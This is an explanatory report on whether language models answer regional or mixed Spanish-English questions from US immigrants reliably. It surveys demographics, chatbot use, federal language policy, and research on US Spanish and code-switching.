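# How reliable language models are for US immigrants who write in regional Spanish or mix Spanish and English

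## Who are the users, and what would reliable answers mean for them?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. People in the United States now ask these chatbots about everyday official matters, such as how to renew a license, whether a clinic sees uninsured patients, or what a letter from an immigration office means. Some of these people write in Spanish, and their Spanish often differs from that of schoolbooks and newspapers. It includes words from Mexico or El Salvador, words borrowed from English, and sometimes a switch into English mid-sentence. Researchers have begun to test whether models answer questions written this way less reliably. Readers can easily misread the results without some idea of who is asking, how a model produces an answer, and what exactly got worse when a score fell.

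### Spanish speakers in the United States

In 2025, 44.9 million people aged five and older spoke Spanish at home, well over half of the 74.2 million who spoke any language other than English there. These figures are from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, as compiled in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*. Of the 74.2 million, 63.1% said they spoke English "very well". The other 36.9% is about 27 million people, close to the "nearly 28 million" with limited English proficiency that the Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* cites. If Spanish speakers matched the average, about 16.6 million of them would speak English less than "very well". This estimate is rough because the share who speak it very well ranged from 44.4% among Vietnamese speakers to 85.2% among Hindi speakers. The survey question is also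 about spoken English, and someone who gets by in conversation may still struggle with an official form.

Many Spanish speakers are not immigrants. The Census Bureau's *National Hispanic Heritage Month* (2026) puts the Hispanic population at 70.1 million in July 2025, or 21% of the country. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about U.S. Latinos* reports that 22.7 million Hispanics, a third of the total, were immigrants in 2024. Since 44.9 million people speak Spanish at home, roughly half of them must have been born in the United States or its territories. Linguists call people who grew up with Spanish at home in an English-dominant country heritage speakers. Their Spanish can differ from that of someone who arrived at thirty, so a test built on one group's writing may not cover the other's. Puerto Ricans are US citizens at birth, so no immigration statistic includes them, but a person who moves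 from San Juan to Orlando also has to learn a new state's offices and rules.

The Congressional Research Service reports 50.4 million foreign-born residents in 2025, or 14.7% of the population. The latest detailed figures on their origins, from Pew Research Center's *What the data says about immigrants in the U.S.*, are for mid-2023, when about half of all immigrants were from Latin America. More than 11 million were born in Mexico, 1.7 million in Cuba, 1.6 million in El Salvador, 1.4 million each in Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, 1.2 million in Colombia, and 1.1 million each in Honduras and Venezuela. The mix of origins varies by area. People of Mexican origin make up 74% of Hispanics in the Los Angeles area, while Cubans are about 40% of Miami's Latinos and Salvadorans about a third of those around Washington, D.C. A test of "regional Spanish" that used only Mexican wording would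 therefore suit Los Angeles far better than Miami.

Only 31% of immigrants born in Central America are proficient in English, compared with 52% of all immigrants. Many Central American immigrants cannot check a doubtful Spanish reply against the official English page, so a bad answer can do them more harm.

The right answer also depends on the user's legal status. Pew estimates that 41% of Hispanic immigrants were unauthorized in 2023, while about 13% of all Latinos are immigrants who have become citizens. A naturalized citizen may vote, but a permanent resident who votes in a federal election commits a crime and risks deportation. An answer about how to register that assumes the reader is a citizen could therefore help a naturalized citizen but seriously harm a permanent resident.

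### What surveys show about chatbot use

Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as adults overall. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026). Among Hispanic respondents, 49% said they use chatbots and 26% said they use them daily, compared with 49% and 24% of all adults. Among Hispanic adults, 41% use chatbots to search for information, 23% to get medical advice and 17% to get news, compared with 39%, 18% and 10% of White adults. Not every difference of this size is statistically significant.

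Health is the best-documented use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Use for physical health did not vary by race or ethnicity, but 19% of Hispanic adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. Among uninsured adults, the figure was 30%. Some users were substituting a chatbot for care they could not get. About one in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and only 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor. Errors affect people who already face greater medical risks. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), a study of AI health tools for people with limited English, cites earlier research that links limited English to misdiagnosis, medication complications and poorer adherence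 to treatment.

None of this gives a usage rate for Spanish-speaking immigrants. Pew breaks its results down by race and ethnicity, so a Spanish-speaking newcomer from Honduras and a third-generation Texan who types only in English are counted in the same group. KFF interviewed only 75 people in Spanish, which gives a sampling error of about 11 percentage points either way, and weighting makes it larger. HispanicAd's *AI Among Hispanics*, from the advertising trade press, reports that 60–65% of Hispanics use AI tools often or occasionally. First-generation immigrants made up just 14% of the sample it describes, though they are a third of all Latinos and, because they are older on average, a larger share of Latino adults.

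Immigrants' habits may differ, but it is unclear how. In a separate KFF survey, 51% of immigrant adults, and 78% of those who were likely undocumented, worried that health care providers would share information about immigration status with enforcement officials. That worry could lead people to use a chatbot instead of going to a clinic, or it could just as easily make them wary of typing anything personal into a company's website.

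### Language policy since March 2025

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the new order revoked a quarter-century-old order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English, and told the attorney general to withdraw and replace the related guidance. It did not forbid agencies to use other languages.

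The Justice Department withdrew its old guidance in April. On July 14 it suspended LEP.gov, the federal website for language-access resources, and promised new guidance within 180 days, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. The department also urged other agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows. It described the aim as minimizing "non-essential multilingual services".

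The Justice Department's memo explicitly encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for people with limited English, as quoted in *US DOJ Urges Cuts to 'Non-Essential Language Services'* by Slator, a translation industry news outlet. A Nextgov report reposted by beSpacific points out that the memo contains little guidance on managing the risks. The report also cites the government's existing advice on digital.gov that agencies "should not rely solely on" machine translation and that a competent human translator should check every text.

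So the policy pushes federal agencies toward automated translation. It also puts indirect pressure on individuals to use chatbots, which are among the more readily available substitutes when an agency drops a Spanish page or phone line. The surveys above did not measure that pressure. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the order and memo bind only federal agencies and do not change the duties of state and local health departments and others that receive federal money. Nine states and 31 local jurisdictions have enacted new language-access laws or policies since 2020, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Shrinking Federal Role, State and Local Governments Step Up Efforts* (2026). A county clinic may therefore still owe a patient an interpreter even if the federal page about that patient's benefits exists only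 in English.

A notice from the IRS, the federal tax agency, titled *Executive Order 14224, Designating English as the Official Language*, states that under the order the English versions of all federal documents are authoritative. An answer that accurately repeats a Spanish leaflet should therefore be graded as wrong if the leaflet disagrees with its English original.

### How a model produces an answer

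Developers train a language model, which is a network of adjustable numbers, on a huge amount of text split into words and fragments of words called tokens. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a great many repetitions, the network has learned a good deal about grammar and the world, because both improve its predictions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. To produce a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "licencia de", for instance, both "conducir" and "manejar" (two verbs for "to drive") are plausible, and their probabilities depend on which country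 the rest of the text suggests. Many chatbots also search for documents before they write, a step called retrieval.

A change of wording therefore changes the input to the calculation, even when a human reader sees no change in meaning. The reply often has the same substance, since the training text contains many ways of asking for the same thing. The tests try to measure how often this happens. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. One poor reply in Spanish and one good reply in English are therefore very weak evidence that the software handles the two languages differently.

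### What counts as a reliable answer

Suppose someone in Houston asks in Spanish how to renew a driver's license. The reply should be correct when it is given and complete enough to act on. "Go to the office with your documents" is correct but doesn't help, because it omits which office, which documents, the fee, and whether the person could renew online.

A reliable answer also has to be about the right country and state. Texas issues driver's licenses through its Department of Public Safety, California issues them through its Department of Motor Vehicles, and Mexico has its own rules. A correct explanation of how to renew a license in Mexico City doesn't help someone renewing one in Houston, but a grader who checks the facts without checking the place might still mark it correct. If the question doesn't name a place, a good reply includes a question about where the user lives or makes clear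 which state it assumes.

The last requirement is equal treatment. Two people with the same need should get the same substance, willingness to help and respect, however they write. A model fails this requirement if it infers from "licencia de manejar" that the writer is undocumented or has little schooling, and shortens or slants its reply as a result. Equal treatment is not enough by itself, because a model could give everyone the same outdated fee.

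Many tests of language models measure only whether answers are correct. A multiple-choice exam, for example, can't show whether a model would forget to mention a document the user needs or answer in a condescending tone. If such an exam shows no difference between two kinds of Spanish, the model's answers could still differ in how complete they are, whether they apply where the user lives, and how they treat the user.

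### One question, four wordings

Standard Spanish here means the Spanish of schoolbooks, newspapers and official documents, which itself has several national norms. US Spanish is the Spanish spoken in the United States, shaped by contact with English and among speakers from different countries. Moving between two languages within a conversation or a sentence is code-switching. The license question can take all these forms:

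| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| English | How do I renew my driver's license? |
| Standard Spanish | ¿Cómo renuevo mi licencia de conducir? |
| Regional or US Spanish | ¿Cómo renuevo mi licencia de manejar? |
| Mixed | ¿Cómo renuevo mi driver's license? |

The labels do not imply a ranking. In much of Latin America, "manejar" is the everyday verb for "to drive." Regional writing can differ by more than a single word.

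Comparing a model's answers to the same question in English and standard Spanish tests whether it is weaker in Spanish. The dialect gap is the difference in score between standard and non-standard wordings of the same task, such as "licencia de conducir" and "licencia de manejar", and measuring it tests whether the model is weaker in some people's Spanish. A question that mixes Spanish and English needs a version in just one of them as its baseline, and the choice of language matters a great deal.

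Some invented numbers show how these get confused. Say a model scores 90 out of 100 on questions in English and 78 on the same questions in regional Spanish. The drop of 12 points looks like evidence that the model handles regional Spanish badly. But write *s* for the score in standard Spanish, and the drop is really the sum of two parts:

(90 − *s*) + (*s* − 78) = 12

If the standard Spanish score *s* is 78, the whole 12-point drop from English comes from using Spanish at all, and regional wording makes no difference. If *s* is 90, the model does as well in standard Spanish as in English, and the whole drop comes from the dialect. If *s* is 75, the model does slightly better with regional wording than with standard. A drop from English therefore doesn't show whether there is also a drop from standard Spanish. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since better Spanish training data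 in general would address the first case but might do nothing for the second. Likewise, a dialect gap of zero doesn't show that the answers are good, since they could be equally poor in both kinds of Spanish.

Whether mixing Spanish and English appears to help or hurt a model can depend on the baseline. If a model scores 90 in English, 80 in standard Spanish and 85 on the mixed version, mixing lowers the score by five points compared with English but raises it by five compared with standard Spanish. One plausible explanation for such a result is that English terms such as "driver's license", which US states use, may help the model identify the right country, even if switching languages makes the sentence harder to process.

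## How does Spanish in the United States differ from standard Spanish?

Some differences between US Spanish and standard Spanish come from the writer's home country, some from English, and some from living among Spanish speakers from elsewhere. Someone who learned Spanish in Madrid would easily understand a question about a "licencia de manejar" (driver's license), but other questions are harder. An immigrant in Houston might type "cuando aplico para la aseguranza tengo que mandar los biles", meaning "when I apply for insurance, do I have to send the bills?" A newspaper reader in Bogotá could stumble over "aplico", "aseguranza" and "biles". The reader might also not see at first that the sentence is a question, because it lacks the question marks that people often leave out when typing in any variety of Spanish.

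### Words from the home country

People have spoken Spanish in parts of what is now the United States since the sixteenth century. The linguist John Lipski's *Varieties of Spanish in the United States* covers the traditional Spanish of New Mexico and the Cuban, Puerto Rican, Mexican and Central American varieties that arrived later. Most speakers today belong to the later groups. Lipski writes in *Is "Spanglish" the Third Language of the South?* (around 2008) that where one national group predominates, its regional Spanish survives with some English words and phrases added.

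Spanish has no single standard against which to compare the varieties spoken in the United States. *Regional Variety Preferences by Teachers in USA* (George and Hoffman-González, 2023) describes eight major dialect zones, five of them in Latin America, and several national standards. Depending on the region, a bus is an "autobús" or a "guagua", and "you" can be "tú" or "vos", each with its own verb forms ("tú tienes", "vos tenés"). Schools do not treat the zones equally. In a survey of 63 Spanish teachers in the United States about which varieties they preferred, 19 of the 80 answers named Mexican or Central American varieties, 19 named varieties from Spain, and only three named Cuban, Dominican or Puerto Rican ones. A teacher may therefore correct a Dominican teenager in New York for a phrase that educated people use in Santo Domingo.

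Some everyday Spanish words, or their meanings, vary by country. *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues, 2025), a strategy report on adapting AI models to different countries, gives the example of "chapa", which can mean a lock or a police officer in Ecuador, a bottle cap or a nickname in Peru, and a denture in parts of Central America. Corn is "choclo" in the Andes, from Quechua, and "elote" in Mexico, from Nahuatl. These differences don't come from English, and a model could misread such words even from a writer who had never left their home country.

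### Words and phrases from English

The most visible English influence is borrowing. "Lonche" comes from "lunch", "troca" from "truck" and "biles" from "bills" ("facturas" or "cuentas" in standard Spanish). Spanish speakers pronounce these words as Spanish and give them Spanish endings. They use other English words unchanged, as in Lipski's example "¿Cuánto pagaste por el iPod?"

A Spanish word can also take on the meaning of an English word that resembles it. "Aplicar" traditionally means to apply a cream or a rule, and the standard verb for applying for a job or a benefit is "solicitar". Many people in the United States, and some in Latin America, use "aplicar" for both. "Forma", traditionally a shape or a way of doing something, is also used for a paper form. "Aseguranza", meaning insurance, is formed differently, by adding an old Spanish ending to "asegurar" (to insure). The usual word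 is "seguro".

People also translate whole English phrases word for word, and linguists call the result a calque. "Te llamo para atrás" copies "I'll call you back", and Lipski reports that nearly all bilingual Latinos use "para atrás" in this way. A reader who knows only standard Spanish would understand something like "I call you backwards". "Está corriendo para presidente" copies "is running for president", where standard Spanish uses "es candidato".

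Lipski points out that people who learned Spanish as a second language have translated many US signs and documents, sometimes badly. For example, an escalator sign in a shopping mall read "no cabalgar descalzo", using the verb for riding a horse to forbid riding barefoot. A user who copies an odd phrase from an official letter may be repeating a translator's mistake.

The best data on which English-influenced words people accept come from a small survey of 122 people in December 2016, reported in *Lexical Geography of U.S. Spanish* (Moreno-Fernández, 2017). For each of 40 words, respondents chose "I use it", "I could use it" or "I would never use it". Sixty-two percent said they used "aplicación" for an application, and 18% said they never would. The figures were 53% and 24% for "registración" (registration), and 38% and 39% for "troca" (truck). Most respondents had been to college, and people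 may not admit to using words that teachers criticize, so the survey probably understates how common some of these words are in working-class speech.

Moreno-Fernández gave every word a Spanish spelling, and only 20% of respondents said they used "gríncar", for "green card", while 65% said they never would. He suggests that people reject such forms because they always see the word in English on documents and signs. If he is right, someone who says "gríncar" in conversation will probably type "green card", and the typed question will look like a mixture of two languages even though the spoken one sounded like Spanish with a borrowed word.

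### What changes with time in New York

English may change the grammar of people's Spanish as well as their vocabulary. Spanish verbs usually show who is acting, so "canto" and "yo canto" both mean "I sing", while English nearly always needs the pronoun. If English does affect their grammar, Spanish speakers with more exposure to it should use subject pronouns such as "yo" and "tú" more often.

Ricardo Otheguy and Ana Celia Zentella tested this in New York. Their team held more than 300 interviews between 2000 and 2005 and analyzed 140 of them, according to Velázquez's (2012) review of their book *Spanish in New York*. The speakers were 15 to 80 years old and had roots in Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ecuador or Mexico. Four in five came from Latin America, and the rest were born and raised in New York.

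Researchers measure this with the pronoun rate, which is the percentage of verbs that have a pronoun, counting only verbs where the speaker could have either used or dropped it. A 24-year-old woman from Barranquilla, Colombia, produced 375 such verbs, 71 of them with a pronoun, so her rate was 19%. Most collections of Spanish have rates between 20% and 40%, according to *Social class and gender impacting change in bilingual settings* (Shin and Otheguy, 2013).

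Shin and Otheguy used the interviews to compare newcomers, who had arrived at 17 or older and had lived in the city for no more than five years, with everyone else, whom they called New Yorkers. The New Yorkers used more pronouns. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) but modest, at 0.42 of a standard deviation. If both groups' rates follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen New Yorker would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen newcomer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

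Their "New Yorkers" included adult immigrants who had stayed longer than five years, so this is not a comparison of immigrants with the US-born. Velázquez reports that rates were particularly high among people who were born in the city, came as small children or had lived there a long time. The change also starts within the first generation. *A multilevel statistical analysis of changes in language use* covers 51,478 verbs, all from immigrants. Those who had arrived between the ages of four and 14 used more pronouns than those who had arrived later, and rates rose with years in the city regardless of age at arrival.

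Among the national groups, Colombians changed most and Dominicans not at all, perhaps because Dominicans arrive with the highest rates and have little room to go up. Each group had only six to eight newcomers, and of the six comparisons only the Colombian one passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Shin and Otheguy noticed that the groups that changed most, Colombians and Cubans, were the most affluent, even though many New Yorkers and visitors associate English-influenced Spanish with poverty.

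Contact with other varieties of Spanish could also raise pronoun use. Caribbean speakers use more pronouns than people from mainland Latin America, so a Mexican in New York hears extra pronouns from Dominican neighbors as well as in English. Linguists call it leveling when regional differences shrink among speakers from different places who live together. Erker and Otheguy (2015), in *Contact and coherence*, looked for leveling in 20 of the interviews. Among newcomers, the pronoun rate was 37% for Caribbean speakers and 18% for mainlanders. Among long-time residents, the rates were 33% and 24%, and the regional difference was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence because the groups were tiny, and Erker and Otheguy say the fall among Caribbean speakers does not appear in the full set of interviews.

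The contexts in which people use a pronoun are a better sign of leveling. In *Language and dialect contact in Spanish in New York* (2007), Otheguy, Zentella and David Livert analyzed 63,500 verbs and found that the factors that lead a speaker to use a pronoun had become more alike across the two regions in the second generation. Overall, though, Velázquez reports that a speaker's region of origin affected pronoun use most, followed by English and then leveling.

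Studies outside New York have not always found that English affects pronoun use. Several studies of Mexican Spanish in the Southwest found no effect. *First person singular subject expression in Caribbean heritage speaker Spanish oral production* also found no clear effect on the use of "yo" among 11 university students in Florida, although the less proficient students used it more. All 11 grew up in the United States, so comparing them with people who did not requires other researchers' figures. The Florida and Southwest studies mostly counted only "yo", while the New York team counted every pronoun, which may explain part of the disagreement.

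Erker and Otheguy also bring together doctoral research on other features of the Spanish in the New York interviews, including the subjunctive. This verb form follows wishes and doubts, as in "espero que Mario venga" (I hope Mario comes), where a plain statement uses "viene". The table compares newcomers with people who were born in New York or arrived before age three.

| Feature | Newcomers | Raised in New York |
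|---|---|---|
| Subjunctive where standard grammar requires it | 98.2% | 86% |
| Subjunctive where it is optional | 66.3% | 46.9% |
| Less usual word orders, such as "feliz es Nicolás" for "Nicolás es feliz" (Nicolás is happy) | 34% | 14% |

Lipski cites similar findings on word order from Carmen Silva-Corvalán, who studied Mexican Americans in Los Angeles. Bilinguals tend to prefer "Juan llegó ayer" (Juan arrived yesterday), where others might just as easily say "llegó Juan ayer". All these changes move toward English, but most of the grammar is unchanged. Even people raised in New York used the subjunctive 86% of the time where textbook grammar requires it. In *Continuidad y cambio en los condicionantes lingüísticos y socio-demográficos*, García-Barroso (2017) concluded that first-generation immigrants' pronoun use showed more continuity with Latin America than change.

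### Newcomers, settled immigrants and heritage speakers

A recent immigrant from Honduras mostly writes Honduran Spanish. The most likely additions are English or borrowed words for things they first encountered in the United States and may not know by any other name. After ten or twenty years, an immigrant may use more borrowed words and slightly different grammar but still have a full command of Spanish.

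Heritage speakers vary far more. Lipski describes less fluent speakers who say "mi blusa es blanco" (my blouse is white, with the wrong gender on "white") or "los muchachos que yo jugaba con" (the boys I played with, with "con" at the end as in English; standard Spanish has "con que yo jugaba"). More fluent heritage speakers may break no rules but have fewer ways of putting things. Lipski argues that critics of US Spanish often mistake the speech of people who are losing the language for that of stable bilingual communities. Otheguy and Zentella go further, arguing that the grammar of New Yorkers who use many pronouns may be simpler than that of other varieties but is just as complete.

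Some changes are subtler than errors. In *Perspective-Taking With Deictic Motion Verbs in Spanish*, a study of storytelling, children in the United States sometimes used "venir" the way English speakers use "come". Monolingual children from Mexico and monolingual adults from Spain never used "venir" in the same task, but a few children in Spain did, so the influence of English may not fully explain the difference.

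Many immigrants from Guatemala, southern Mexico and the Andes grew up with an Indigenous language such as Mam, K'iche', Mixtec or Quechua, so Spanish is their second language and English, if they speak it, their third. Capdevila and colleagues estimate that four to five million people speak Mayan languages and seven to ten million speak Quechuan languages. A Mam speaker who learned Spanish as an adult might make the same error as a heritage speaker and write "mi blusa es blanco", but often can't ask again in English, as a heritage speaker usually can. The New York researchers balanced their sample by origin, class, education, English level and several other characteristics, but Velázquez doesn't list first language among them, and Guatemala is not one of the six countries. That leaves a large gap in the evidence about some of the people with the fewest alternatives to a chatbot.

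### What changes when people type

Nearly all the studies above recorded speech, and typing removes some of the differences they found. The clearest regional difference in New York is in pronunciation. Erker and Otheguy found that Caribbean newcomers dropped the "s" at the end of a syllable 47% of the time, compared with 12% for mainland newcomers. Someone who says "lo papele" will usually still write "los papeles" (the papers), so a voice assistant would encounter the dropped "s" but a model reading typed questions usually would not.

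Pronoun rates in speech may not hold for typed text either. *Orality and overtness* (McCarley, 2025) found that, in a collection of Latin American and European Spanish texts, how closely a text resembles speech strongly predicts how often it includes subject pronouns. Chat messages fall somewhere between conversation and formal writing.

When typing Spanish, people sometimes leave out accents, the tilde on "ñ" and the opening question mark because they are in a hurry or their keyboard is set to English. Those who had little schooling in Spanish may spell by ear. In Latin America "s", "z" and soft "c" sound the same, "b" and "v" sound the same everywhere, and "h" is silent, so "voy a hacer" (I'm going to do) can become "boy a aser". Many people also shorten "que" to "q" and "porque" to "xq". None of this is unique to the United States. A teenager in Mexico City with standard grammar types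 the same way, so a test that compares careful standard Spanish with sloppy US Spanish couldn't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of spelling.

Most missing accents do no harm. "Solicito" without its accent means "I apply", but "mi esposo solicito asilo" can only sensibly mean "my husband applied for asylum". A few missing accents make a sentence ambiguous. "Si" means "if" and "sí" means "yes" or adds emphasis, so "si trabajo pierdo mis beneficios" could mean "if I work, do I lose my benefits?" or "I do work; am I losing my benefits?" Someone asking the second question may already have income to report.

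Punctuation matters more in Spanish than in English because a Spanish yes-or-no question can have the same words as a statement. "Ya califico para Medicaid" means "I already qualify for Medicaid," but with question marks it means "Do I qualify for Medicaid yet?" If a model takes the question as a statement, it may accept as fact what the user wanted to check.

### One dialect or several, and whether to call it "Spanglish"

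Linguists disagree about whether US Spanish is a single variety. Moreno-Fernández treats it as one more variety of Spanish, widespread and stable enough to have its own dictionary and perhaps its own standard. Lipski wrote around 2008 that no uniform US dialect had emerged or was likely to, partly because most families shift to English within two generations. In his account, US speakers do differ from people in their home countries, but the differences vary so much from city to city that hardly any are common to all. Lipski also argues in *The evolving interface of U. S. Spanish* that stable contact varieties have emerged, but there can be several local varieties without a national one.

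Moreno-Fernández also expects regional varieties within US Spanish, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The number of dialects also depends on which features are compared. In the New York data behind *Apuntes preliminares sobre el contacto lingüístico y dialectal en el uso pronominal*, pronoun use distinguishes Caribbean from South American speakers, but not Cubans from Puerto Ricans. Comparing vocabulary would give more groups. Capdevila and colleagues propose a separate "Latin American - Miami" variety for AI products and rely on the city's role in Latin music to justify it.

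The two people who led the New York study disagree about the word "Spanglish". Otheguy objects to it, and said in an interview with Bookhamer (2015), in *The Spanglish Problem*, that it "does not have a referent that I can recognize". Casielles-Suárez (2017) quotes his article with Nancy Stern, which says that Spanish in the United States is "not centrally characterized by structural mixing with English". On this view, the word suggests a broken hybrid when people are simply speaking Spanish. Otheguy prefers the term "popular Spanish in the United States".

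Zentella agrees that speakers are competent and follow rules. In her study of Puerto Rican children aged six to 11 in New York, 95% of 1,685 switches between languages respected the grammar of both. But in *Linguistic Intolerance* (2023), she defends the word "Spanglish" because many of the people it describes have adopted it with pride. She and a colleague had their students interview 115 Latinos in 2010. Of the 84 who said they spoke Spanglish, 83% favored the label, compared with 42% of the 31 who said they did not. This was a convenience sample, so the results can't be generalized to all Latinos, but they are evidence against the idea that only outsiders use the term. She adds that Otheguy's alternative term covers many people who never mix languages, so it doesn't identify the mixing she wants to name.

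In 2014 the Royal Spanish Academy, which publishes the best-known Spanish dictionary, defined "espanglish" as a way of speaking that mixes elements of Spanish and English, "deformándolos" (deforming them). After petitions with more than 400 signatures and protests abroad, the Academy removed "deformándolos" from the definition.

Otheguy and Zentella disagree about how the label "Spanglish" affects the people it describes, and a survey is unlikely to resolve that. Lipski raises a more practical objection for test builders. He found people using the word for borrowed words, calques, switching mid-sentence, heritage speakers' errors, second-language learners' Spanish and even mock Spanish such as "no problemo", so a test set labeled "Spanglish" could contain any of these. Spanglish dictionaries are also an unreliable source. Zentella reports that 80 people who said they spoke Spanglish had heard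 or used only 16% of the entries in a well-known dictionary by Ilan Stavans.

### Which differences can change a question's meaning

Readers who know only standard Spanish can tell when they don't know a word, such as "biles", and can ask about it or look it up. A familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning is riskier because they can misunderstand it without noticing. Most of the words below appear in Moreno-Fernández's work on English influence.

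| Word | Usual standard meaning | Possible meaning in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| parada | stop | parade |
| carpeta | folder | carpet |
| ganga | bargain | gang |
| vacunar | to vaccinate | to vacuum |
| soportar | to put up with | to support |
| preservativo | condom | preservative |

The meaning of these words is usually clear from context. "Ganga" means "bargain" in standard Spanish, but an asylum seeker who writes that a "ganga" threatened them almost certainly means a gang. Other sentences make sense either way. "¿Dónde está la parada?" could refer to a bus stop or a parade, and a parent who writes "yo soporto a mis hijos" in a question about taxes may mean that they support their children or that they put up with them. Words from immigrants' home countries can also be ambiguous. "Guagua" means a bus in the Caribbean and a baby in much of the Andes, so a model could misread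 a question about car seats that uses the word.

The grammatical changes that linguists have measured most carefully usually don't affect meaning. "Yo voy y yo nado" means the same as "voy y nado" (I go and I swim). The extra pronoun can even make a sentence clearer, since verb forms such as "trabajaba" can mean either "I was working" or "he or she was working." Wrong gender endings and English-like word order rarely change the meaning either.

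The subjunctive occasionally changes a sentence's meaning. "Busco un abogado que hable español" means the writer is looking for any lawyer who speaks Spanish, while "que habla español" suggests that the writer has a particular lawyer in mind. A heritage speaker may use the second form for both meanings, but a sensible reader would still offer a list of Spanish-speaking lawyers.

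## How and when do bilingual speakers mix Spanish and English?

Someone whose Spanish has barely changed in the United States may switch to English halfway through a sentence, as in "Necesito renovar mi driver's license antes de mi appointment" (I need to renew my driver's license before my appointment). Recordings of real conversations show that the people who switch most within sentences tend to know both languages well, and that they almost never switch at certain points. Before this evidence, many linguists took this kind of code-switching as a sign that a speaker was losing control of one language. Uriel Weinreich, a pioneer in the study of language contact, wrote in 1953 that the ideal bilingual changes language to suit the situation, but "certainly not within a single sentence".

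### Twenty speakers in East Harlem

*Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (Poplack, 1980) is the classic study. Poplack studied 20 Puerto Ricans, most of them from a single block of East Harlem in New York. Her colleague Pedro Pedraza, a member of the community, recorded them in interviews, at domino games and while they gossiped. The 66 hours of tape contained 1,835 switches between languages, or about 28 an hour.

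Fewer than 1% of the switches broke Poplack's proposed word-order rule, the equivalence constraint. No one attached a Spanish ending to an English word while keeping its English pronunciation, as in "eat-iendo" for "eating". Speakers switched without a pause or false start 96% of the time, so they were not usually searching for a word.

About half the switches could hardly have broken the word-order rule, because they were whole sentences or detachable phrases such as "you know". But even if all the violations were among the 851 switches inside sentences, about 2% of those switches at most would have broken the rule.

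Speakers differed in how they switched:

| Speakers | Share of their switches that fell within a sentence |
|---|---|
| Bilingual | 53% |
| Stronger in Spanish | 31% |
| Learned English by age 7 | 59% |
| Learned English at 8–13 | 52% |
| Learned English after 13 | 30% |
| Women | 56% |
| Men | about 33% |

People who were stronger in Spanish mostly added short English tags such as "you know" to Spanish sentences. This let them take part in the local way of talking without risking a grammatical mistake. Poplack concluded that switching within a sentence is a skill and a rough measure of how well someone knows both languages.

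Language dominance, sex, the age at which people learned English and where they worked each had a separate statistical effect on switching. But the study had only 20 speakers, so a few talkative people had a large influence on the results. Two women, Sally and Lola, produced 36% of all the switches. High school graduates seemed to switch within sentences more than others did, but nearly all of that group's switches came from two bilingual women who had learned English as children. The study also shows little about newcomers, because 18 of the 20 speakers had lived in the mainland United States for at least ten years.

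### Which mixed sentences sound right

The equivalence constraint, as Sankoff and Poplack formulate it, requires the words on either side of a switch to be in an order that is grammatical in both languages. "Tell Larry que se calle la boca" (tell Larry to shut his mouth) meets this condition because the Spanish clause comes where English would also have a clause. Poplack cites a 1974 experiment by Gingràs in which 94% of the bilinguals found it acceptable. All 26 Mexican American participants rejected another invented sentence, about a man who visited yesterday and would like John to get a new car: "El man que came ayer wants John comprar a car nuevo." One problem is "a car nuevo", since English speakers put "new" before the noun. Another is "wants John comprar", which copies an English construction that Spanish lacks.

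In Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix-language model, one language, the matrix language, supplies a sentence's word order and most of its small grammatical words and endings. The other, the embedded language, supplies words or phrases within that structure. "Mi hermana perdió las keys" (my sister lost the keys) fits the model because the verb ending and the article are Spanish and only "keys" is English. "Mi hermana perdió the llaves" sounds odd because, according to the model, it puts an English article in a sentence whose matrix language is Spanish.

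The two accounts differ on some sentences. Articles come before nouns in both languages, so "perdió the llaves" satisfies the equivalence constraint even though it sounds wrong. Poplack's own counts from East Harlem fit Myers-Scotton's prediction, since no speaker inserted a lone English article or other determiner into a Spanish sentence. "Compré un car nuevo" (I bought a new car) is normal under the matrix-language model, as an English noun in a Spanish frame, but it appears to break the equivalence constraint.

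Jeff MacSwan objects to both accounts. He argues that bilinguals need no special rules for mixing, such as ones about "the switch point" or "the matrix language", because each word has the grammatical requirements of its own language and a sentence works if all of them are met. He can also point out that a rule about word order alone can't explain why bilinguals tend to reject sentences such as "The students had visto la película" (the students had seen the film), where the word order is the same in both languages.

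Myers-Scotton and her colleagues replied that MacSwan's approach doesn't explain why one language supplies most of the grammatical words in a mixed sentence. Poplack replied that because people look down on code-switching, asking them whether an invented sentence is acceptable may reveal their opinion of mixing instead of their grammar. In a later commentary, *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) adds that bilingual speakers had produced relatively few of the supposed counterexamples to her rules, and that most of those examples involve single words.

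Her reply is strong against isolated examples, but "had visto" is harder to dismiss. Recordings can show that people avoid a combination, but not why. The dispute matters less for ordinary questions to a chatbot. All three accounts treat "mi driver's license" as ordinary, and none predicts that a fluent bilingual would say "a car nuevo." But a researcher who makes test questions by replacing random Spanish words with English ones will produce sentences that few people would write.

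### When an English word counts as Spanish

A borrowing such as "lonche" follows Spanish grammar, while a switch keeps the grammar of the language it comes from. In a study of East Harlem, Poplack counted "es posible que te mogueen" (they might mug you) as entirely Spanish because "mogueen" has a Spanish verb ending and Spanish pronunciation. She counted "leo un magazine" (I read a magazine) as a switch if the speaker pronounced "magazine" as in English, and as a borrowing if they pronounced it as in Spanish.

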